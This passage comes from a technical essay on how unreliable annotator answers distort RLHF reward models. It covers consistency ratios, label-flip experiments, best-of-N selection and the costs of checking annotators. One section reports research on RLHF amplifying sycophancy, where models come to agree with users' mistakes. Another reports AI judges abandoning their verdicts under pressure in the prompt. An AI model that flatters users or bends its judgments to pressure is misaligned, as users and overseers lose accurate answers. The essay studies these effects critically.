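| Rates nearly everything near 100 | 90, 92, 94, 96, 98 | 0, 92, 94, 96, 98 | 10 | 899 | 0.01 |

The ratio suggests that the first annotator has no real preferences, even though they might give exactly the same ten scores a month later. The second annotator gets a nearly perfect result despite rating a harmless question about privacy as almost the worst thing a user could ask. The single 0 makes the random sets vary a lot, so the privacy scores look very consistent by comparison.

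Real annotators will seldom be this extreme, but in the researchers' own statistical model, the ratio seems to depend more on the requests than on the people. Of the variance left to themes, annotators and unexplained causes, themes account for about 51% and annotators for about 11%, as one would expect if some themes contain a wider range of harm than others. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that age, politics, education and other traits hardly predict the ratio. They conclude that developers can't screen out inconsistent annotators in advance, but this doesn't follow if the ratio doesn't measure inconsistency very well.

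The same problem affects their finding that consistent annotators judge more harshly. Annotators with ratios below the median gave scores 13.19 points higher on average than those with ratios above it, and the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. The researchers infer that inconsistency makes the data more permissive. But a harsh annotator who puts most requests near 100 has little room to vary within a theme. On a scale from 0 to 100, the variance can be as high as 2,500 when the average score is 50, but no higher than 900 when the average is 90. Dividing by V(random) removes some of this effect, but some can remain, as the second annotator in the table shows.

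A better check would use the pairs of similar requests. If annotators with high ratios also scored the two requests about apps more erratically, that would be some evidence that the ratio measures inconsistency. Otherwise, the ratio would mainly measure how much people distinguish one case from another.

### How many labels change

Ghafouri and colleagues say that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority judgment on 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five annotators at random and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. They did this separately for all the annotators, the more consistent half, and the less consistent half.

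According to their appendix, the majority changed for 17 prompts when they kept the consistent half and for 11 when they kept the inconsistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the possible percentages are:

- 17/150, or 11.3%, for keeping only consistent annotators
- 11/150, or 7.3%, for keeping only inconsistent annotators
- 28/150, or 18.7%, for the two added together

Only the sum comes close to 18.6%, and it matches exactly if the last digits are dropped instead of rounded. The headline figure therefore seems to add the results of two opposite filters, which no developer would apply together. The figure for the filter the claim describes should be 11.3%.

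Even the 11.3% figure needs a comparison with chance. Suppose that 54 of 100 annotators call a request harmful. If a developer removes 50 of the 100 annotators at random, there is about a 16% chance that most of those who remain will call it harmless. PluriHarms deliberately concentrates on borderline requests, so removing annotators at random would also change some of its labels. The researchers would need to show that removing inconsistent annotators changes more labels than removing the same number at random.

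Some labels should also change simply because one half of the people is harsher. If the halves are the same size, keeping only the half that scores 13.19 points higher raises the average by about 6.6 points, which will move some requests above the cutoff of 50. Dividing people by any trait correlated with harshness would also change some labels. In the PluriHarms data, Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher scores and more educated people gave lower ones.

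Li and colleagues also provide some evidence that individual scores are more than noise. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 one person's scores on 100 requests and asked it to predict that person's scores on the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given the group's average scores instead. The person's earlier scores could not have helped if the later ones were unrelated to them. But much of the improvement may come from learning that a person is generally harsh or lenient, so it doesn't show that they have settled views on particular requests.

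### Steady averages

Unstable individual answers can produce very stable averages. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's reply. They made versions of 258 conversations with the advertisement before the reply, early in it, late in it or after it. Annotators compared these versions two at a time, choosing one or calling a tie, and answered six questions about each pair, such as which they preferred overall. In half the comparisons, a label marked the advertisement as sponsored.

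To see whether the results were reproducible, the researchers repeatedly split the conversations into two random halves. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model with ties to each half and checked whether the four positions scored similarly in both. For overall preference, this split-half reliability, where 1 is perfect, was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it.

That is a good result, but it says very little about any single answer. The 18,576 judgments work out at exactly one for each comparison and question, so nobody knows whether the same annotator would have answered the same way again. The reliability formula for averages gives a rough idea of how weak the individual answers could be. Each half contains 129 conversations, and each position appears in three of the six pairs, which makes 387 comparisons per position. If only 7% of the variation in single answers reflected a real difference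 between positions, an average of 387 would still have a reliability of:

0.07 / (0.07 + 0.93/387) = 0.97

Ai and colleagues also trained a model on these judgments and tested it on new ones. There were three possible answers, and the model predicted the annotator's answer only 51% of the time with the label and 56% without it. Predicting individual judgments was evidently much harder than reproducing the average.

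Averages aren't always so stable. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people from PRISM, the top ten models had fairly similar chances of being the collective favourite. There were more models to choose from, the best ones had similar scores, and people had talked about different things.

Averages can be reproducible and still be wrong, because a bias that affects most answers will appear in both halves of the data. Ai and colleagues split the data by conversation, not by annotator, so one person's answers could end up in both halves. If many annotators skimmed the ends of long replies, for instance, the last position would have the same undeserved advantage in both halves.

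The effect of the label shows most clearly why reliability isn't enough. These are the overall preference scores for each position, which add up to 1:

| Position of the advertisement | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Early in the reply | 0.235 | 0.208 |
| Late in the reply | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the reply | 0.281 | 0.364 |

People preferred the advertisement late in the reply when the label was absent and after the reply when it was present. Although the preferred positions differ, both results have a reliability above 0.96, so each would probably hold if the study were repeated.

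Annotators can reasonably reverse their preference when an advertisement is labelled, since the label may interrupt a transition that otherwise seems pleasantly smooth. The developer still has to decide which result answers their question. Even without the label, the annotators knew to look for an advertisement because the questions mentioned one, whereas an ordinary user might take it for part of the chatbot's advice. A developer can't learn from unlabelled comparisons, however many they collect, where such users would accept an advertisement if they knew it was one.

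## How each kind of answer changes a trained model

Collecting more comparisons makes a reward model's scores steadier, but not necessarily right. The gap between two replies' scores depends on the share of annotators' choices each reply received, so faulty answers distort the gap by changing those shares. The calculations below assume enough data for the reward model to match the shares exactly.

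### Coin flips shrink the gap

Suppose that annotators who have a view choose reply A over reply B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.20 in Bradley-Terry scores. If 40% of all answers are coin flips, A's share becomes:

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.74

The gap falls to 1.05. More generally, if p is A's share of the real answers and g is the share of coin flips, A's recorded share is:

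0.5 + (1 − g)(p − 0.5)

This is above one half whenever p is, so A still wins, but the developer needs more data to see it. For a close pair, the developer needs about 1/(1 − g)² times as many answers to be equally sure which reply is ahead, or 2.8 times as many when g is 0.4.

Random clicks by careless annotators have the same effect. An annotator who reads the scale backwards has twice the effect, because a random click is wrong only half the time. If a share f of the answers is reversed, 1 − 2f replaces 1 − g in the formula. Constructed preferences also shrink the gap if different considerations occur to different annotators. For example, if the true gap is 1 and these considerations push half the annotators towards A by 1 and the rest towards B by 1, the recorded gap is 0.80.

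With three or more replies, coin flips are sure to preserve the order only if they are spread evenly across the pairs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when all pairs are compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each reply wins. Suppose that, without coin flips, A would beat B 60% of the time, B would beat C 86% of the time and A would beat C 90% of the time. A and C are both long and technical, so 90% of the answers comparing them are coin flips, and A's share against C drops to 54%. A now wins 57% of its comparisons on average and B wins 63%, so the reward model ranks B first, although no annotator was biased towards it.

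### Why uneven gaps matter in training

Shrinking the reward gaps evenly doesn't change which of two replies is rated better, but it does affect the last step of training, which uses the size of the gap. With a penalty of β for moving away from the starting model, the best possible trained model multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If A and B were equally likely at the start, their odds become e^(d/β) to 1, where d is the gap between their rewards.

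Suppose annotators never guess about code but choose at random in 40% of comparisons about political refusals. When they aren't guessing, they pick the better reply 90% of the time on both topics. At a β of 0.5, the trained model gives the better reply 98.8% of the time on code and 89% of the time on politics. Lowering β to 0.24 would bring politics up to 98.8%, but it would also raise the odds of the better reply on code to about 10,000 to 1. Optimising that hard would amplify even small errors in the code scores, which the penalty is there to prevent, so no single β suits both topics.

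Small reward gaps also slow training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a model very slowly if it gives likely replies nearly the same score. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance of the rewards to the power of −1/3, so shrinking every gap from 2.20 to 1.05 would raise it by about 64%.

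If reward differences shrink by the same proportion on every topic, developers can restore them by multiplying all the rewards by a constant. Some training methods, such as GRPO, rescale the rewards separately for each prompt, which would also largely correct shrinkage that varies by topic. But on prompts where nobody had a preference, this rescaling enlarges whatever accidental differences the reward model has learned.

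### A shared pull can reverse the order

People with no opinion often guess in the same direction, as they did about the invented Public Affairs Act. Suppose that 70% of annotators with a view prefer A, a short explanation of tax law. The other 40% of the annotators can't follow either explanation, and 90% of them pick B because it is longer. A's share is then:

0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.46

The reward model now scores B above A. If the guessers had tossed coins instead, A would have received 62% of the votes. If g is the share of raters who guess, h is the share of guessers who pick B, and p is the share of the other raters who pick A, the order reverses when g(h − 0.5) is larger than (1 − g)(p − 0.5).

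When annotators share a bias, such as favouring longer replies, collecting more answers only makes the developer more certain of the wrong result. Randomising the order of the replies cancels a bias towards the left or right position, but not a bias towards length, because a reply is equally long in either position. Constructed preferences can also create a shared bias if every annotator reads the same instructions and those instructions make one consideration prominent.

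Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed a tendency to favour replies that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. They assumed unlimited data, so the effect they describe doesn't come from small samples. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the choices, agreement earns a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing reply over a correcting one are positive. This average can be negative even if annotators usually choose the agreeing reply. For example, if they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild approvals.

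Optimisation then enlarges the difference. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time and agreement earns 0.5 more reward. With β = 0.25, the trained model agrees about 65% of the time, and with β = 0.1, about 97%. Balancing the dataset between users on opposite sides of an issue wouldn't help, because annotators who reward agreement reward it on both sides.

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When they selected the highest-scoring of several replies, choosing from a larger number increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

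The experiment supports the second half of the argument, that optimisation enlarges a gap in the rewards. It gives less support to the first half, because the researchers studied the scores, not the annotators who supplied the training data. A reward model could also favour a false reply because it doesn't know the facts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) extends the same reasoning to shifts in annotators' state while they work, and proposes an audit to detect them.

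### Two readings produce a compromise

When half the annotators read "helpful" as "informative" and half as "supportive", the reply with a dozen facts ties with the calm reply to the panicking user. Suppose a third reply gives a few facts in a kind tone, and each group scores its own favourite 2, the other group's favourite 0 and the third reply 1.2. The third reply beats each of the others 54% of the time in the pooled data, so it gets the highest reward, even though each group would choose its own favourite over it 69% of the time.

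Here, 73% of both groups would rather get the calm reply than the facts, but the reward model cannot learn that from their answers about helpfulness. A compromise may be sensible between people who want different things, but these groups mostly want the same thing. *PEBS* (2026) similarly points out that when annotators use a rating scale differently, pooling their ratings fits an average rater who may not match any actual annotator.

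Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the effect of mixing criteria, using Anthropic's public dataset of chatbot conversations. Annotators had judged half the pairs of replies by which was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was more harmless. The researchers trained reward models on each half separately and on both together, then tested them on pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm.

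| Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both halves was worse at each task than the model trained only for that task. Here the developer knew which criterion applied to each pair and could have fitted two reward models. When annotators interpret one instruction in two ways without saying so, the developer has no record of which interpretation applied to each pair.

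### What happens when labels are flipped

Wu, who secretly swapped people's choices in one experiment, also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. The study used the same Anthropic dataset, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu randomly reversed 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the training labels, then trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu repeated the training from five random starts for DeBERTa and three for Gemma.

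Wu estimates that flipping 16.3% of labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma halved the average gap between their scores for preferred and rejected replies. Arithmetic partly explains these figures. A model that matched the flipped choice rates exactly would lose half its gap at 25% flips for a nearly even pair, at about 19% for a pair with a 90% choice rate, and at lower rates for clearer pairs. Gemma's 32.6% is above that 25% maximum, so something else in its training must have affected its gaps. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

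Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred reply higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. With 50% flipped, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance. This is also expected, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, which random flips mostly preserve.

Wu concludes that developers could miss the damage because they usually judge reward models by accuracy. But the experiment left its test labels unflipped, while a developer's test labels would normally have the same faults as the training labels. With 30% of both sets flipped, measured accuracy would fall from about 67% to 55%. The developer would see a poor score but, without a clean version for comparison, might well attribute it to the difficulty of the task.

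A small change in accuracy can also hide many changes in how individual pairs are ranked. At 10% flips, the corrupted model ranked 11.3% of pairs differently from the clean one. Part of that may be ordinary variation, since two clean models trained from different random starts would also differ on some pairs. The correlation between score and length also rose, from 0.16 in the clean model to 0.29 at 30% flips.

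When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the signal nearly disappeared in both models, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. DeBERTa's choices differed from the clean model's on 40% of test pairs after the first change and 23% after the second. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns.

This result matters because people waver most over close pairs, but wavering would have a smaller effect. Wu reversed every label in the selected group. Annotators who chose at random would reverse only about half of those labels, which would remove the information in them without teaching the model the opposite preference. The experiment is closer to a shared bias toward the wrong answer on every close pair.

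The same conversion applies to the main results. If a share g of answers are coin flips, only g/2 of the labels are flipped, so 16.3% flipped labels correspond to coin flips on about 33% of answers, and 32.6% to about 65%. Flipping 50% of labels corresponds to nobody having a preference about anything. These flips are also artificial rather than observed non-attitudes. Wu chose which labels to flip at random, while real guesses may favour the longer reply or cluster on difficult subjects.

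### Choosing the best of 64 replies

Wu then tested whether corrupted scores lead to worse choices. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the reply it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64 (best-of-N selection), and the clean reward model graded the selected replies. With clean labels, selection raised the grade by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% corruption, selection was effectively no better than picking at random.

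Every corrupted reward model still gave its own picks higher scores as N grew. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation, and it would mislead a developer who watched only those scores. The rise is expected, though, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be larger than the highest of four even if the numbers are random. The grades are also limited because they came from the clean reward model, so they measure agreement with that model rather than whether people would have liked the replies.

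Other evidence suggests that a small amount of corrupted feedback can affect a trained model more than accuracy implies. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a 10% increase in flipped preferences can cut a trained model's win rate by 30%.

### Can better reward models repair the damage?

Since all this damage has a mathematical form, a developer might hope to correct for it without asking which answers are preferences. Several tools exist for this, and each works on some faults and not others:

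| Tool | Coin-flip answers | Shared pull | Two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss corrected for a fixed flip rate | Corrects for them if the developer knows the rate | No | No |
| Flip rate estimated for each pair | Gives doubtful pairs less weight | Not if it favours one kind of reply | No |
| Separate settings for each annotator | Finds people who guess on everything | Only where annotators differ | Only with separate scores for each annotator or group |
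| A range of scores for each reply | Detects a spread, not its cause | No | Detects a spread, not its cause |

The first tool reverses the shrinkage. If every label has a chance ε of being flipped and A's recorded share is p′, the true share is (p′ − ε) / (1 − 2ε). With 40% coin flips, ε is 0.2, and a recorded 74% becomes 90% again. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds this correction into direct preference optimization. It replaces the usual penalty L with:

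[(1 − ε) × L(label as recorded) − ε × L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the penalty that clean labels would have given. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts ε between 0.05 and 0.2 for most real annotation, which would mean that annotators chose at random on 10 to 40% of answers. That range is too wide to be much help. A developer would correct 74% to 80% by assuming an ε of 0.1, and to 90% by assuming 0.2. If annotators simply had a mild preference, the correction to 90% would be wrong.

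Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip rate for each pair, rather than assuming a single rate, from the length of the replies, how predictable the text is and how far apart the current scores are. A pair with a rate of 0.5 gets no weight, which is a reasonable way to treat a non-attitude, although their theory assumes that the annotator has a true preference and something outside flips the label. Because the method uses the size of the length difference but ignores which reply is longer, it can learn that annotators make more errors when lengths differ, but not that the errors favour the longer reply.

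Fitting separate parameters for each annotator can identify someone who clicks at random or rates everything 20 points too high. *PEBS* estimates how each annotator uses the scale and pulls those estimates towards the group's average, so that a few odd ratings don't have too much influence. But a single reliability score can't describe someone who has firm views on code and guesses about tax law.

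### A range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed giving each reply a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance of choosing A over B is:

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. A large σ suggests that something missing from the data affects how people judge the reply. On the Anthropic dataset, the text explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% for both together, so the method detected the mixture without any information about it.

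To use the warning, the researchers scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its range of possible scores. Their best version scored the harmful reply higher 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary reward model, while agreement on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from the cautious scoring rule, since the same model without it scored the harmful reply higher 32.1% of the time.

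Comparisons alone can't determine the size of σ, because doubling every μ and every σ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* and add two labels for each reply, indicating whether it passes a low standard and a high one. If the low standard is 0, the high one is 1, and a reply has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 16% chance of passing the second, then μ and σ must both be about 0.5. Their method did better than other reward models on four datasets with divided judgments. However, the labels that set the scale for people's disagreement came from AI judges and other reward models.

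A single σ also can't show whether opinion forms one broad group or two opposed ones. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows the reward distribution to have several peaks, and finds that multiple peaks appear more often where annotators' ratings conflict. Two peaks could still reflect either two readings of "helpful" or two sets of values. And if all annotators share a bias towards longer replies, the distribution may have one narrow peak in the wrong place.

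### What only new data can settle

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) describe a comparison by three quantities: the average direction of the answers, the lasting disagreement between people, and the share of answers that hide a tie, a refusal or no preference. They prove that a reward model can recover only the first from one anonymous, forced choice per person. A 50–50 split, for example, could come from a group in which everyone is torn, a group divided into two fixed camps, or a group in which nobody has a preference.

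Asking the same people again measures lasting disagreement, which is twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often the same person changes their answer. In the two camps, different people disagree half the time but the same person never changes their answer. Among people who are torn, both rates are 50%. Letting people abstain measures the hidden share directly. A developer needs both methods because each measures something the other doesn't.

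The proof assumes that people with no preference choose at random with equal odds if forced to choose, and abstain if allowed to. Guessers who favour longer replies violate the first assumption, and satisficers violate the second. A bias that annotators share also changes the average direction, so neither retests nor an option to abstain would reveal it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three replies, not just comparisons of two.

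The case for existing tools is therefore strongest when the developer has collected retests and offered a "cannot judge" option. A statistical model can then do much of what the classification is meant to do, without using its labels. If the developer has only ordinary comparisons, a more elaborate model has to estimate more quantities from the same information.

### Would AI judges avoid the problem?

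Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from written rules or AI oversight could avoid inheriting annotators' biases. Wu tested how firmly fifteen AI judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, stick to their choices. Each model judged 200 pairs and gave reasons. Wu then sent a calmly worded message that attributed the opposite choice to the model and asked it to elaborate.

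Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. The models could check the claim against their first answers, which were still in the conversation. When Wu had them first answer with just a letter, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, including from 1.5% to 51.7% in DeepSeek-R1. Six models still rejected nearly every false claim.

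Models switched their choice much more often under open pressure. In this condition, the message correctly stated the model's choice but called the other reply "much better" and asked the model to reconsider. The median switching rate was 91.4% among the thirteen models with usable results.

The experiment shows that these judges' verdicts could depend heavily on an opinion in the prompt. A developer whose instructions hinted at the preferred answer could push thousands of verdicts in the same direction. But the figures don't mean that 91% of AI judgments are unreliable, because a developer normally records a judge's first answer and has no reason to argue with it. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

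Replacing annotators with one AI judge may therefore remove many random answers but leave a stronger systematic bias. A judge that favours long or agreeable replies will favour them in every comparison. Using several different judges would help only if they didn't share that bias, which is doubtful when developers have trained many of them on similar human preferences.

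## Choosing a treatment for each kind

Better reward models and AI judges still leave some faulty answers in the data, so a developer has to decide what to do with them before training. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that each kind of answer needs its own treatment. They don't think a noise model with extra parameters would be enough, because it would not distinguish answers that carry no information about values from answers that are informative as long as the wording stays the same.

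### The case for separate treatment

Their conclusion follows only if four things are true:

- Faulty answers have different causes.
- A treatment that works for one cause does harm when the cause is different.
- Developers can identify the cause often enough.
- The improvement in the trained model is worth the extra cost.

A rater may have no view of tax law, be torn between fairness and candour, or read "helpful" as "informative". These are different problems, even if they lead to the same vote.

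Excluding an answer makes sense when the annotator has no preference, because no statistical method can recover one. It discards useful data when the annotator has a real preference but finds the choice hard. Better elicitation, such as asking about fairness and candour separately, can help a torn annotator weigh both, but it may create an opinion in someone who had none. Repairing the question helps annotators who misread it, but the new wording may leave those who understood it and disagreed with no way to say so. Pluralistic modelling, which keeps separate preferences for separate people or groups, preserves settled disagreement but also noise.

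Identifying the cause of a faulty answer is much harder. A retest can't separate guessing from a weak leaning, and no consistency test can detect a stable misreading. Ghafouri and colleagues call it "an open empirical question" whether filtering or weighting answers by their diagnostics produces better reward models. So there is good reason to treat different kinds of faulty answers differently, but much less reason to trust any particular set of treatments.

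### What a wrong diagnosis costs

| What produced the answer | What the developer takes it for | Treatment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | A minority taste | Personalise the model | The system keeps acting on a guess |
| No preference | A judgment that needs more thought | Explain the issue and ask again | The explanation supplies the opinion |
| An unsettled preference | No preference | Exclude it | The data loses close trade-offs and the people who find them hard |
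| A judgment that depends on the wording | Settled disagreement | Model each group separately | The groups may only reflect which wording people saw |
| A different reading of the question | Carelessness | Remove the annotator | A careful worker leaves and the vague word stays |
| Different values | Different readings | Rewrite the question | The new wording rules out one side's view |
| Carelessness | A vague question | Rewrite the question | The random clicks continue |

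It is easy to personalise a model to noise by accident. Suppose a chatbot shows new users ten pairs of replies, each with one formal and one casual reply, and the users pick at random. About 11% of them will split their choices 8 to 2 or more unevenly, and so will seem to have a strong preference. Acting on that apparent preference does little harm if the user doesn't mind either style. It does more harm if the user is guessing between explanations of tax law and happens to pick the more confident one eight times, because the system will then keep giving confident explanations whether or not they are right.

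*T-POP* (2025) tested a system that learns a user's tastes during use, with some of the user's choices randomly flipped. The system tolerated moderate flipping, but its performance fell sharply beyond 50% and nearly collapsed at 90%, as expected when most choices are reversed. The more useful finding is that errors concentrated early did more damage, because the system did not yet have a stable estimate of the user's tastes. A new user's first answers may also be the ones they have thought about least.

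*CoPL* (2025) reports a similar problem with reward models built for individual users. These models were trained on labels that another model had predicted for each user, and they did considerably worse than a best-case comparison model. The paper attributes the gap to noise in the labels.

Discarding an unsettled view creates the opposite problem. Suppose that 80% of annotators always choose reply A, while the other 20% lean towards B and choose it 70% of the time. B gets 14% of the votes. On a retest, an annotator with a 70:30 leaning gives the same answer 58% of the time. If a developer drops everyone below 70% agreement, enough retests will remove the whole minority, and the remaining data will look unanimous for A.

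*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for keeping such differences because an averaged reward model can't tell full agreement from an even split. That claim is too strong, since a Bradley-Terry model gives a large reward gap for a unanimous vote and none for an even one. The objection holds when developers reduce each comparison to its majority label before training, because votes of 5 to 0 and 3 to 2 then look identical. But personalized models fix this only if the two dissenters in the 3-to-2 vote had a view.

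### From diagnosis to training weight

Suppose 100 annotators judge which of two replies is more helpful to the user panicking about a presentation. Sixty choose the reply with a dozen facts and 40 choose the calm one. The developer then repeats the comparison, rewords it, offers a "cannot judge" option, and asks each annotator what they took "helpful" to mean. The annotators also judge some pairs in which one reply is obviously broken.

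| Diagnosis | Annotators | Original votes (calm–facts) | Treatment | Training weight | Votes used (calm–facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 10 | 5–5 | Exclude | 0 | None |
| No view | 15 | 3–12 | Exclude | 0 | None |
| Read "helpful" as "informative" | 25 | 3–22 | Ask a repaired question | 1 for the new answer | 18–7 |
| Changed with the wording | 20 | 8–12 | Keep both answers | 0.5 for each | 10–10 |
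| Stable, with the intended reading | 30 | 21–9 | Keep | 1 | 21–9 |
| Total | 100 | 40–60 | | | 49–26 |

The original votes put the facts ahead by 0.41 in Bradley-Terry scores. After treatment, the calm reply is ahead by 0.63.

The 20 annotators whose answers changed with the wording each gave one vote to each reply, so keeping both answers at half weight counts them as ties. Excluding them would widen the calm reply's lead to 0.89. The smaller gap from keeping them is more accurate if they found the replies nearly equal, but not if the second wording confused them.

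Consistency tests alone would have made the result slightly worse. The 25 annotators who read "helpful" as "informative" would pass them, and so would the 15 with no view if they always guessed by length. With these two groups kept alongside the 30 stable annotators, the facts would win 43 to 27, or 61% of the votes instead of the original 60%.

Most of the change came from repairing the question. If the 25 annotators had kept their original votes, the factual reply would still have won by 41 to 34. The result therefore depends on the new wording, which might be "Which reply would leave this user better able to cope tonight?" A critic could fairly object that this wording strongly steers annotators toward the calm reply.

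Diagnosing every vote this way is also expensive, because the repeats, the rewordings and the repaired question add 225 judgments to the original 100, not counting the planted pairs. A developer would more realistically diagnose a sample, estimate how common each fault is for each type of question, and then change the task for everyone.

### What the checks cost

Ghafouri and colleagues propose three levels of checking:

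| Level | Checks | Stated extra cost | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | Repeat 5 to 8% of each annotator's items | 5–10% | Finds very unreliable annotators |
| Targeted | Also reword 10 to 15% of items | 15–25% | Finds items sensitive to wording |
| Research-grade | Repeat 20 to 30% after one or two weeks, show people both wordings, vary the order, compare groups, interview 10 to 20 annotators | 50% or more | Can find different readings of the question |

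In the paper's example of the lightweight level, five annotators each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents a judgment, which costs $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 judgments and $250. Repeats should come in a later session or after at least 20 other items, so that annotators don't just remember their answers.

The repeats add proportionally little work here because each annotator judges so many items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person, so at these rates each person must judge roughly 190 to 400 items. If 500 people judged 20 items each, a 5% rate would give one repeat per person, which is enough to estimate the group's average consistency but not to judge any individual's.

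Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate. An annotator who matches on 17 of them has an observed consistency of 85%, but the true figure could easily be between 64% and 95%. The 100 repeats per person in the $5,000 example narrow this range to between 77% and 91%. Checking annotators against an expert also takes many answers. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 answers per annotator to keep mistakes reasonably rare.

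The figures for the targeted level are inconsistent. The heading gives 15 to 25%, but the worked example arrives at 7 to 10%. In the example, the 500 repeats and 200 judgments from people who see both wordings cost $350 in total, or 7%. The example also allows two to four hours of skilled work to write 1,000 pairs of wordings, or 7 to 14 seconds a pair. That is far too little time to write a new version, let alone check that it means the same thing. At three minutes a pair, the work would take 50 hours and could cost more than the extra judgments.

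One of their examples shows why the checking matters. They treat "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?" as equivalent. An annotator could reasonably consider a request for insulting jokes harmful but not dangerous, and the test would mark those answers as inconsistent.

The research-grade level roughly doubles the cost of annotation, so the $5,000 job would cost about $10,000, not counting the statistical analysis and interviews. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend it for widely used datasets and high-stakes applications. It is also the only level that can detect the misreading that determined the result in the worked example.

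A developer then has to decide how large a change counts as inconsistent. One suggestion is to repeat items with an obvious answer and set the threshold 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above their average change. That would probably be too strict for items without an obvious answer, because people in the kidney experiments almost never wavered in easy cases but often did in controversial ones. The developer would then mistake ordinary hesitation for a fault.

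### Filters and weights

The simplest way to use the results is to exclude annotators or items that fall below a threshold. The consistency of an item is the share of annotators who give it the same answer twice. Alternatively, the developer can give each annotator a reliability score and minimise a weighted penalty:

L = Σ Reliability(a) × L(a)

Here L(a) is the penalty for annotator a's answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest calculating reliability as either a weighted average of the consistency measures or the lowest of them. If the replies keep their positions except in the order test, someone who always clicks the one on the left scores 1 for time, 1 for wording and 0 for order, for an average of 0.67. A careful annotator who wavers over close calls might score 0.85, 0.80 and 0.80, for an average of 0.82. Using the average gives the person with no preferences about four-fifths of the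 careful annotator's influence, while using the minimum gives them none.

Raw consistency is also a poor weight, because a person who tosses a coin still matches half the time and so gets a weight of 0.5. Liu and colleagues' model suggests a correction. If η is the share of items an annotator considers carefully, and a careful annotator repeats an answer with probability 1 − δ/2, then:

agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

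Solving for η gives (2 × agreement − 1) / (1 − δ). An annotator who tosses a coin now gets zero. For an annotator with 85% agreement, η is 0.70 if careful people never waver (δ = 0), 0.78 if δ is 0.1, and 1 if δ is 0.3. The same record can therefore come from someone who guesses on three items in ten or someone who never guesses. The developer has to get δ from another source, and it will be larger for questions about gun control than for questions about broken code.

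Weighting also can't correct a fault that all annotators share. If they all guess on 40% of items, giving each annotator a weight of 0.6 multiplies the whole penalty by 0.6 and doesn't change the best-fitting scores. Weighting helps only when some answers are better than others and the developer knows which.

Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest splitting the variance of ratings into a part due to artifacts and a part due to preference, using people's inconsistency to estimate the first. Suppose ratings of one reply have a variance of 400, and the differences between each person's two ratings have a variance of 300. Each difference combines the variation in two ratings, so the within-person variance of a single rating is 150, which leaves 250 for preference. But the 150 includes honest hesitation as well as artifacts, and the 250 includes misreadings that people repeat in both ratings, so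 the calculation doesn't fully separate artifacts from preference.

### Who disappears when developers exclude answers

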